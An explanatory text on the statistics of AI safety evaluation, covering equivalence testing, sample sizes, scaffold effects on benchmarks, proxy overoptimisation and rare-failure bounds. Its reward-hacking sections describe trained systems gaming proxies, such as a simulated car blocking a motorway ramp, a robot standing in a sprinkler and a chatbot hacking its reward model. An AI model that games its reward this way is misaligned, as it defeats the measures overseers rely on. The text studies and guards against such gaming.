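Gringras (2026) studied how the software around a language model affects its safety scores in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He used a margin of 2 percentage points, which he chose as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. When psychologists have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That would be a poor default for safety, because a team that could afford fewer labels would get a wider margin and be allowed to accept more harm.

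A wider margin makes equivalence easier to conclude. The interval from −0.23 to 0.83 points passes with a margin of 1 point and fails with a margin of 0.5. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make any result pass. The team has to write its claim, including the margin and whether it will use one test or two, before anyone sees the outcome labels. Gringras registered his margin publicly before collecting data.

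### How many cases the test needs

Suppose both systems have the same true violation rate p. Adapting Lakens's formula for averages to rates, the number of cases needed from each system is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p) × (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / Δ²

Here α is the accepted chance of wrongly concluding equivalence, 1 − β is the power, and each z is a point on the standard bell curve. With p = 2%, a margin of 1 point, α = 5% and 80% power:

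n = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.01² ≈ 3,360

The team needs about 3,400 labelled cases from each system. Halving the margin quadruples this number, and the 0.2-point margin above would require about 84,000.

Either test can fail by chance, so the formula uses β/2 to split the 20% allowance between them. Non-inferiority has only one test and uses β, which lowers the requirement to about 2,400 cases per system. Some published formulas for equivalence also use β, including the one in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. Running both tests with 2,400 cases per system would give only about 60% power.

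These figures apply when the true difference is zero. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a version of the formula for unequal rates, which subtracts the expected difference from the margin in the denominator. If the new system's true rate is 2.3% and the old one's is 2.0%, only 0.7 points of the margin remain, and the team needs about 5,300 cases per system for 80% power.

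A sample can also be too small for TOST to show equivalence, even when the observed difference is zero. If both observed rates are exactly 2%, the team needs about 1,060 labelled cases from each system for the 90% interval to fit within a margin of 1 percentage point.

### Paired and clustered data

A team can often reduce the number of labels by testing both systems on the same cases. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful answer from any chatbot, and pairing removes this shared variation from the comparison. For paired measurements, the variance of the average difference is

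(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₂) / n

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results. The stronger the correlation, the narrower the interval.

With yes/no labels, only the pairs that disagree contribute to the difference. Suppose both versions of a chatbot answer the same 1,500 prompts. On 22 prompts both answers are harmful, on 11 only the new answer is, and on 8 only the old one is. The difference is (11 − 8)/1,500 = 0.2 points, and its standard error is

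√(11 + 8 − 3²/1,500) / 1,500 ≈ 0.29 points

The 90% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.68, so the versions are equivalent within 1 point. If the team ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −0.66 to 1.06, which extends past 1 point, and the team could not conclude equivalence.

*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn to act from camera images and written instructions. Such robots usually refine each planned movement over several computing steps, and the study used paired trials to test whether one step works as well. With an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points, 23 of 36 comparisons in simulation showed equivalence, 6 showed a clear difference and 7 were inconclusive. The trials on physical robots were smaller. One robot opened an oven in 42 of 100 attempts with each method, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −9.6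 to +9.6 points, which is far too wide to show equivalence within 3 points.

*Clustered* data contain groups of similar cases, such as several answers from one conversation. Ten answers from one conversation carry less information than ten answers from different ones, so the team needs to multiply its sample size by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 10 answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the required number of answers per system rises from 3,360 to about 6,400.

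This multiplier applies when each group belongs to only one of the systems. If both systems handle the same groups, accounting for the grouping can narrow the interval instead. In Gringras's study, each model answered nearly all questions in every configuration. For one configuration, treating the answers as independent gave a 95% interval of −1.7 to +0.2 points, while resampling whole questions gave −1.2 to −0.2. The estimated effect was the same, but only the second interval excluded zero.

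### Agent scaffolds and measured safety

A *scaffold* is software that manages a model's prompts, tools and intermediate steps. Gringras tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first may then revise. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

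Averaged over all benchmarks, the share of answers scored as safe was 75.9% with direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The ReAct and multi-agent effects were both statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests), but they were also equivalent to zero within 2 points, with 90% intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28. These two scaffolds probably lower the average score slightly, but the reduction is too small to matter by the standard Gringras set beforehand.

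The results for individual benchmarks are less reassuring. The table gives the change from direct use in percentage points, with 90% intervals. A dagger marks equivalence within 2 points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.21 (−0.72 to 0.31)† | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 0.28 (−1.13 to 1.70)† | 2.06 (0.85 to 3.31) | 0.24 (−1.54 to 2.07) |
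| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.63 (−0.06 to 1.29)† | 4.13 (3.20 to 5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusing only harmful requests) | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to 0.28)† | 6.68 (5.04 to 8.35) |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons are equivalent. Six intervals lie entirely outside the margin, and two cross its edge. For map-reduce on sycophancy, the difference test and the equivalence test are both inconclusive, because the interval includes zero but extends 0.07 points beyond the margin. The number of equivalent comparisons depends on the margin, and based on the published intervals it would be 1 with a margin of 1 point, 5 with 3 points, and 6 with 5 points.

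The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is small because gains on two benchmarks nearly offset a 7.6-point drop on BBQ, a test of social bias. A team that relied on the average would miss that drop. Averages over models can hide even larger effects. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These figures describe benchmark scores, which are themselves proxies. Map-reduce usually removes the multiple-choice options from the partial questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions could change safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, so map-reduce's low scores may partly reflect the question format rather than less safe behaviour.

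### An inconclusive result

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, asked whether AI agents fix more software bugs if they plan before they start. They limited each attempt to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of new text, and set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Agents that planned with a description of the bug succeeded about 46% of the time, and those that started immediately succeeded 55% of the time. (The study gives the difference as −10.0 points, because it counts one missing result as a failure.)

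An ordinary test gave p = 0.099, so the difference was not significant. The TOST p-value was 0.50 because the estimate was exactly at the edge of the margin. The 95% interval ran from −20.4 to 0.0 points, so planning might have made no difference or cut the success rate by 20 points. A report of "no significant difference" would have hidden the second possibility.

The study had 240 attempts per method, but these covered only 40 bugs, each attempted six times. The interval implies a standard error of about 5 points. With that much uncertainty, TOST would have had only about a one-in-five chance of showing equivalence even if planning truly made no difference. If other bugs varied as much as these did, the study would have needed about 90 bugs for 80% power.

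### Three questions about a proxy

A finding of equivalence from TOST can count for or against a safety proxy, depending on what the team compares.

A team that uses the proxy to monitor a violation rate needs to know whether the share of cases the proxy flags matches the share that violate the constraint. It subtracts the second share from the first, using the same labelled cases for both. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* describes the same kind of comparison between automated and manual laboratory tests of drug tablets. Finding the two shares equivalent supports using the proxy to estimate the violation rate under the conditions tested.

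A team that uses the proxy to make decisions needs to know whether those decisions lead to the same outcomes as decisions based on labels. Suppose a company randomly divides 20,000 chatbot answers into two halves. A classifier decides which answers to block in one half, and experts decide in the other. Separate reviewers then find that harmful answers that reached users made up 0.9% of the first half and 0.7% of the second. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the difference is 0.41 percentage points, so the classifier is non-inferior with a margin of 0.5 points. The company also has to compare how many safe answers were blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would let no harm through. This experiment is expensive, but it tests the classifier in the way the company plans to use it.

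The team can also test whether systems with different proxy scores have the same outcome. Equivalence here counts against the proxy. Suppose one planner's average risk score is three times another's, but their collision rates are equivalent within 1 point. If the proxy had predicted a rise from 2% to 6%, that prediction was wrong. The result would be weaker evidence against the proxy if the predicted difference were smaller than the margin, and a result from one pair of planners is weak evidence about others. The interpretation of any TOST on a proxy, including those in Wang's navigation study, depends on which of these comparisons it makes.

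### Equal averages without agreement

Suppose a team labels 1,000 cases. The proxy flags 50 of them, and 50 violate the constraint, but only 3 of the flagged cases are violations.

| | Violation | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 47 |
| Not flagged | 47 | 903 |

Both averages are 5%, so the difference is zero. Its standard error is √(47 + 47)/1,000, or 0.97 points, and the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points. The proxy's average is therefore equivalent to the true rate within 2 points (p = 0.02).

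However, the proxy misses 47 of the 50 violations, and 47 of its 50 flags are wrong. Flagging 50 cases at random would catch 2.5 violations on average, so the proxy is barely better than chance. Its 90.6% agreement with the labels is also misleading, because most cases are safe and random flagging would agree with the labels on 90.5% of cases on average.

Drug researchers know this limitation well. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* points out that showing equal averages does not establish that two drugs produce similar responses. More data won't reveal the problem. With 100,000 cases in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about ±0.16 points, and the evidence for equal averages would look even stronger.

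This proxy would also be unreliable for monitoring the average, because it flags 6% of violations and 4.9% of safe cases. If the true violation rate doubled to 10%, the proxy's flag rate would rise only from 5.0% to about 5.1%. To detect this problem, the team needs to report recall and the false positive rate alongside the TOST result, and repeat the comparison of averages on groups of cases with different violation rates.

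## Testing the proxy under optimisation

A proxy's measured accuracy applies to the base distribution, the cases the system produced before anyone selected or trained on the proxy. Optimising for the proxy moves the system towards cases the team may never have labelled.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers violate the constraint. A harm classifier gives nearly all of these a higher risk score than any safe answer. But one answer in 1,000 is a violation in an unusual format, and the classifier gives it the lowest risk score of all. These answers are only 2% of violations, so the AUC is still 0.98. The developer then adds best-of-n sampling, keeping the answer with the lowest risk score. The user gets a violation if any of the n answers has the unusual format, or if all n are ordinary violations:

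violation rate = 1 − 0.999ⁿ + 0.049ⁿ

| Answers to choose from (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 5.0% | 0.44% | 0.40% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |

The average risk score improves at every step. Violations become about 12 times rarer at n = 4, but from n = 52 onward they are more common than with no selection. A held-out set of 1,000 answers would contain about one answer in the unusual format, so the team could easily miss the problem.

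Teams can also apply optimisation pressure unintentionally. A developer who writes 50 system prompts and keeps the one with the best safety score is doing best-of-50 selection. A robot planner that compares 1,000 candidate routes is more likely to find one whose risk the score underestimates than a planner that compares 10.

### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether any proxy is safe to optimise without limit. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *reward* is a score where higher is better, such as a risk score with its sign reversed. A proxy is *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

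Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 points and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

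Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Allowing only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. But if only a finite set of policies is allowed, other unhackable proxies always exist.

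The condition is too strict for practical use because a single pair of policies can make a proxy fail it, even if no realistic search would find them. Any learned harm classifier would almost certainly fail it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

### Correlation on the base distribution

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before training on the proxy. An *r-correlated proxy* is one whose Pearson correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

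They define *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy gets a lower true reward than the same base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking in this sense is a surrogate paradox in which a search process causes the change.

This threshold can be too lenient for a safety decision. In the example above, best-of-16 gives four times as many violations as best-of-4, but it doesn't count as reward hacking because the rate is still below the original 5%. A base system may also be too dangerous to release. The team therefore needs an absolute limit on violations.

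Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

- π₀ is the base policy and π is the optimised one.
- R is the true reward and P is the proxy.
- J(π, R) is the average true reward under policy π, and J(π, P) is the average proxy reward. In long tasks, later steps count for less.
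- σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy.
- r is their correlation under the base policy.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures optimisation pressure. To calculate it, take each case that π produces, divide its frequency under π by its frequency under π₀, average these ratios over the cases π produces, and subtract 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically.

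The theorem requires that π never does anything π₀ has no chance of doing.

The proof scales both rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and writes the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. The error's variance under the base policy is 1 − r². Optimisation makes some cases more common and others rarer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any rise in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

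The largest guaranteed gain is smaller for weaker proxies, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. It is 0.63 × √χ² at r = 0.9 and 0.27 × √χ² at r = 0.5.

### The guarantee for best-of-n sampling

Suppose the proxy scores of a chatbot's answers follow the same bell curve for every prompt. Best-of-n sampling makes an answer at percentile u (from 0 to 1) appear n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as before. Averaging this ratio over the returned answers and subtracting 1 gives

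χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1

For n = 4, χ² is 16/7 − 1 ≈ 1.29. The best of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is (1.03 − √(0.19 × 1.29)) / 0.9 ≈ 0.59 standard deviations of true reward.

| n | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
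| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.66 | none |
| 64 | 31.25 | 2.34 | none | none |

The guarantee no longer holds by n = 6 when r = 0.5, but it lasts until n is in the high fifties when r = 0.9.

Losing the guarantee doesn't prove that the system has become worse. If the proxy and the true reward together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the true gain is r times the proxy gain. At r = 0.9 and n = 64, that is 2.1 standard deviations, although the theorem guarantees nothing. But another true reward with the same correlation might fall steeply among the answers the proxy scores highest, and the correlation alone can't show which case applies.

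The team also has to estimate r, and the guarantee is sensitive to errors in it. If r = 0.9 is estimated from 100 labelled answers, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.93. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain for n = 16 falls from 0.66 to 0.43 standard deviations, and it is nearly zero by n = 32.

Rare violations are a bigger problem for the theorem. If 1% of answers violate the constraint and the proxy follows a bell curve, the correlation between the proxy and a yes/no label can't exceed 0.27, even if the proxy ranks every violation below every safe answer. By n = 3 the guarantee no longer holds, although best-of-3 with this perfect ranking would return a violation only once in a million prompts. The theorem is therefore more useful for outcomes that vary smoothly, such as clearance from obstacles, than for rare events.

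Training can change a system much more than best-of-n sampling does. If a chatbot originally gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 times and training makes it answer that way every time, χ² is at least 999. At r = 0.9, the proxy would then have to rise by about 14 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

### Reward hacking in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings. In each one, the proxy and the true reward correlated under the base policy.

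- In a traffic simulation, the true reward was a short average commute and the proxy was average speed. The trained car stopped on a motorway ramp and blocked everyone behind it, so traffic on the motorway moved faster.
- In a pandemic simulation, the system chose the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the system gave insulin. The true reward measured the patient's health risk, while the proxy put the cost of the insulin first.
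- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.
- In the chatbot experiment, a small reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so −599 is much worse than −72.6.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best χ² penalty |
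|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five. A proxy can therefore correlate with the true reward on the base distribution and still be a dangerous target. The result doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose known examples of reward hacking and tuned the training to produce it. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pan and colleagues that found reward hacking in five of nine settings, but its proxies were also built by hand for the purpose.

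The "true" reward in the chatbot experiment was also a reward model, with 8 billion parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on it for comparison because they found that, with enough optimisation, the chatbot could hack it too. The experiment therefore measures how far a small proxy departs from a larger one, and the larger one's scores may not reflect all of the damage.

The last column shows the effect of a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The theorem suggests maximising

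J(π, P) − λ × √χ², with λ = σ_P × √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.9, λ is 0.44 standard deviations of the proxy, and at r = 0.5 it is 0.87. A system that exactly maximises the guaranteed change in true reward can't do worse than the base policy, because staying at the base policy guarantees a change of zero. But Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one with the highest true reward, which requires outcome labels.

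The choice of penalty also matters. Developers usually penalise changes in a chatbot's choice of words using the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The KL divergence grows slowly when a rare answer becomes common, whereas the χ² divergence grows in proportion to the ratio. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-64 raises the KL divergence from 1.8 to 3.2 but χ² from 7.3 to 31.

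In longer tasks, small changes in each action can add up to a very different result. One glucose controller gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the system reached improved on the base policy in this task, while penalising changes in actions did not. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but for an agent that works through many steps, the team needs to compare the situations it reaches.

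### Overoptimisation curves

An *overoptimisation curve* plots the true reward against optimisation pressure. The usual starting point for language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true gain under best-of-n sampling roughly followed

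gain = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is highest at d = α/(2β) and gone at d = α/β. In terms of KL divergence, which is d², the whole gain is lost at four times the pressure that gives the best result. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with ln d in place of d inside the brackets fitted better.

This formula describes a gradual decline, but later results show that the decline can be sudden. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their chatbot with a series of penalties, each about a third as strong as the last. The median true reward under the base policy was 16.37.

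| Penalty coefficient | True reward with χ² penalty | True reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |

With the χ² penalty, the true reward rose over the first seven settings and then fell far below the base policy at the eighth. A team extrapolating from the first seven would have predicted further improvement. The same coefficient doesn't mean the same pressure for both penalties, but the KL column has a similar drop after its peak at 0.025.

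Repeated training runs can also differ greatly near the drop. At one setting in the traffic task, the median true reward over five runs was −1,350, well above the base policy. But the standard deviation was 30,000, so at least one run must have failed badly. A team that trained only once at that setting could easily have seen a good result and concluded that that much optimisation pressure was safe.

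### Raising the pressure in steps

A team can measure this curve for its own proxy before deciding how far to optimise it.

1. Choose a measure of pressure. For best-of-n sampling, n is enough. For training, use the KL divergence or an estimate of χ². Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² by training a classifier to tell the new system's cases from the base policy's.
2. Fix the pressure levels, the number of labels per level and the highest acceptable violation rate in advance. Start with no optimisation and increase the pressure in small steps, for example by doubling n.
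3. At each level, run the optimised system on new inputs. For training, repeat the whole run with several random seeds.
4. Collect outcome labels for a random sample of the results. The labellers should not know the pressure level or the proxy score.
5. Plot the average proxy score and the violation rate against pressure, with a confidence interval for each point.
6. Find the point where the proxy keeps improving but the outcome stops improving or gets worse. Set the permitted pressure below it, at a level where the upper end of the interval for the violation rate is acceptable.
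7. Label another fresh sample at the chosen level, to avoid the winner's curse.

Old labels can't replace the fresh ones in step 4, because they describe the cases the system produced before the pressure increased. For a dangerous system, the tests have to run in simulation or where no user receives the answers.

In the example with the unusual format, suppose the team labels 2,000 returned answers at each level and finds violations at exactly the expected rates: 100 with no selection, 8 at n = 4, 32 at n = 16 and 124 at n = 64. The 95% interval for the violation rate is about 0.2% to 0.8% at n = 4 and 1.1% to 2.3% at n = 16. The classifier's scores still improve from n = 4 to n = 16, but the violation rate clearly rises, so the team should allow at most n = 4. With only 200 labels per level, the team would expect about one violation at n = 4 and three at n = 16, too few to tell the two rates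 apart.

The limit applies only to the kind of optimisation the team tested. Malik and colleagues found that reward models that were good at choosing among 16 answers did not always work well for training. Changing the classifier, the starting model or the search method can move the point where proxy and outcome diverge, so the team has to measure the curve again after any such change. It also shouldn't extend the curve beyond the highest level of optimisation it tested, because the chatbot's true reward fell so suddenly.

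### Training against every reward with the same correlation

A correlation of 0.9 is compatible with many different true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and m as the policy's average proxy reward, the lowest possible true reward is

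r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

At r = 0.9, this raises the guarantee for best-of-4 from 0.59 to 0.72 standard deviations. However, both guarantees reach zero at the same pressure, so the new formula doesn't allow a larger n. At n = 64 it gives −0.10, so a true reward that correlates at 0.9 with the proxy can actually fall, and the loss of the guarantee isn't just a weakness in the proof.

Liu and colleagues compared their *max-min* method with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on the same five tasks. The max-min policy had a much better worst case in the traffic task (−268 standard deviations, against −19,600) and in the chatbot task (−0.10, against −1.84). But its actual true reward was lower in both, at 12.7 instead of 16.9 standard deviations above the base policy for traffic and 5.4 instead of 8.3 for the chatbot. In the pandemic task, the max-min policy did better on both measures, and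 the policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty finished below the base policy in Liu and colleagues' runs, with a true reward of −12.84 compared with −12.01.

The max-min policy reduces the possible damage, but its worst case was still below the base policy in all five tasks. These figures also leave out situations the base policy never reached, where the true reward could be anything.

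A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and it raised the worst-case reward above the base policy's in the traffic and pandemic tasks. But the variant helps only if the team knows which features matter. When Liu and colleagues calculated the worst case using features the proxy had left out, the reward fell below the base policy's again.

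Both versions need a value for r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best one, and they picked the value whose policy had the best worst-case performance. In the traffic task, training with r = 0.9 gave far worse results than training with r = 0.3, even when they assumed a correlation of 0.9 in the evaluation. A team with outcome labels can at least measure r on the base distribution and start from the lower end of its confidence interval.

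### Repairing the proxy with feedback

If the proxy and the outcome part too early, the team can try to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and add a learned correction. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
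2. Pair its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one already in use.
3. Ask people which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the preferences so far, and add it to the original proxy.

Training on the current proxy produces behaviour that exploits the proxy's mistakes, so people see those cases early. A random sample from the base distribution might contain none of them.

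If people prefer run A but the proxy prefers run B, the method could correct the ranking by raising A's score or lowering B's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty for changing the score of the preferred run, so the method tends to lower B's. This suits cases such as the blocked motorway ramp, where the proxy rated bad behaviour too highly. A second penalty discourages changes to pairs the proxy already ranked correctly. Both penalties weaken over time, in case the proxy's mistakes are of a different kind.

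On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer preferences to reach good policies. A statistical model of human choice generated these preferences from the true reward, with random errors. Real people may make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a chatbot answer that only sounds safe, and the correction would then add those mistakes to the proxy.

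After repairing a proxy, the team has to repeat the stepped test with fresh outcome labels, because the correction was fitted to failures found in earlier rounds of training and others may appear in the next round. The team can't count the preferences used for the repair as evidence that it worked.

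## Rare failures and how many labelled cases are needed

A dangerous system can show no violations in a test if its violations are rare. Testing more independent, labelled cases lowers the violation rate that could plausibly go undetected.

### What zero violations can show

If a system violates the constraint at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

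The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system with a violation rate above this bound would have shown at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound after n labelled cases with no violations is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Cases, none a violation | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
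|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The camera-guided robot had no collisions in 30 runs in one of its box layouts, but a robot that collides in 9% of runs would match that result about one time in 17. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 cases. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

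The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the team finds one violation and about 6.3/n if it finds two. All these bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for zero violations is about 3.7/n.

The same formula gives the chance that an unsafe system passes, which Kaur calls *false certification*. A chatbot that violates the constraint on 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. With 2,100 prompts, the chance is still 12.2%. The team needs 2,995 prompts to bring it below 5%. If the true violation rate were 1%, 299 would be enough.

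### How much a clean result should change the team's mind

The 59.4% is not the probability that a chatbot which passed is unsafe. That also depends on how likely the chatbot was to be unsafe before the test. Kaur separates the two by calculating a *likelihood ratio*, which compares the chance of a clean result under two hypotheses. The system has either an elevated violation rate p or an acceptable rate r × p, where r is below 1:

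likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the team thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have a violation rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 prompts without a violation, the ratio is 0.77, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.073 and the probability would fall to 7%.

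To reach a target ratio τ, the team needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The target should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur sets τ = 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. If L is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01.

The table gives the number of clean cases Kaur calculates for several claims, with r = 0.5. The columns are violation rates of the unsafe system.

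| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violation rate is below a stated 95% bound | any n | any n | any n | any n |
| The odds of an unsafe system fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

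Passing all 520 AdvBench prompts is therefore enough to reduce by at least 90% the odds that a chatbot has a 1% failure rate, but not enough to halve the odds that it has a 0.1% failure rate. A developer whose chatbot passes every prompt can report a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, whatever the true rate is.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is true whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. But above 0.27%, one failure in 520 is fewer than we would expect from the unsafe system, so both results favour the safer hypothesis. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that a clean test outweighs a known failure.

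### Rates too low for any feasible test

If a team can label at most N cases, it can solve the sample-size formula for the lowest rate at which a clean result reaches the target:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, the lowest rate at which a clean result can halve the odds is about 0.0014%, or one violation in 72,000 cases. Kaur concludes that below that rate, developers should look for other kinds of evidence rather than ask for larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, because nobody has measured most of the relevant rates.

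The boundary depends partly on the acceptable rate and the budget assumed. If the acceptable rate is close to zero instead of half the elevated one, the team needs only half as many cases. An automated grader could check ten million answers instead of 100,000, which would lower the boundary a hundredfold. But a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would raise about 10,000 false alarms for people to check, and the developer would still need to know how often it misses a kind of violation that almost nobody has seen.

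Kaur's calculation assumes independent cases and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers raises the measured rate and can bring it above the boundary, but the test then supports a claim about a broader constraint. The results also apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur used a text similarity score to compare AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts averaged about 0.18 similarity to each other but less than 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks.

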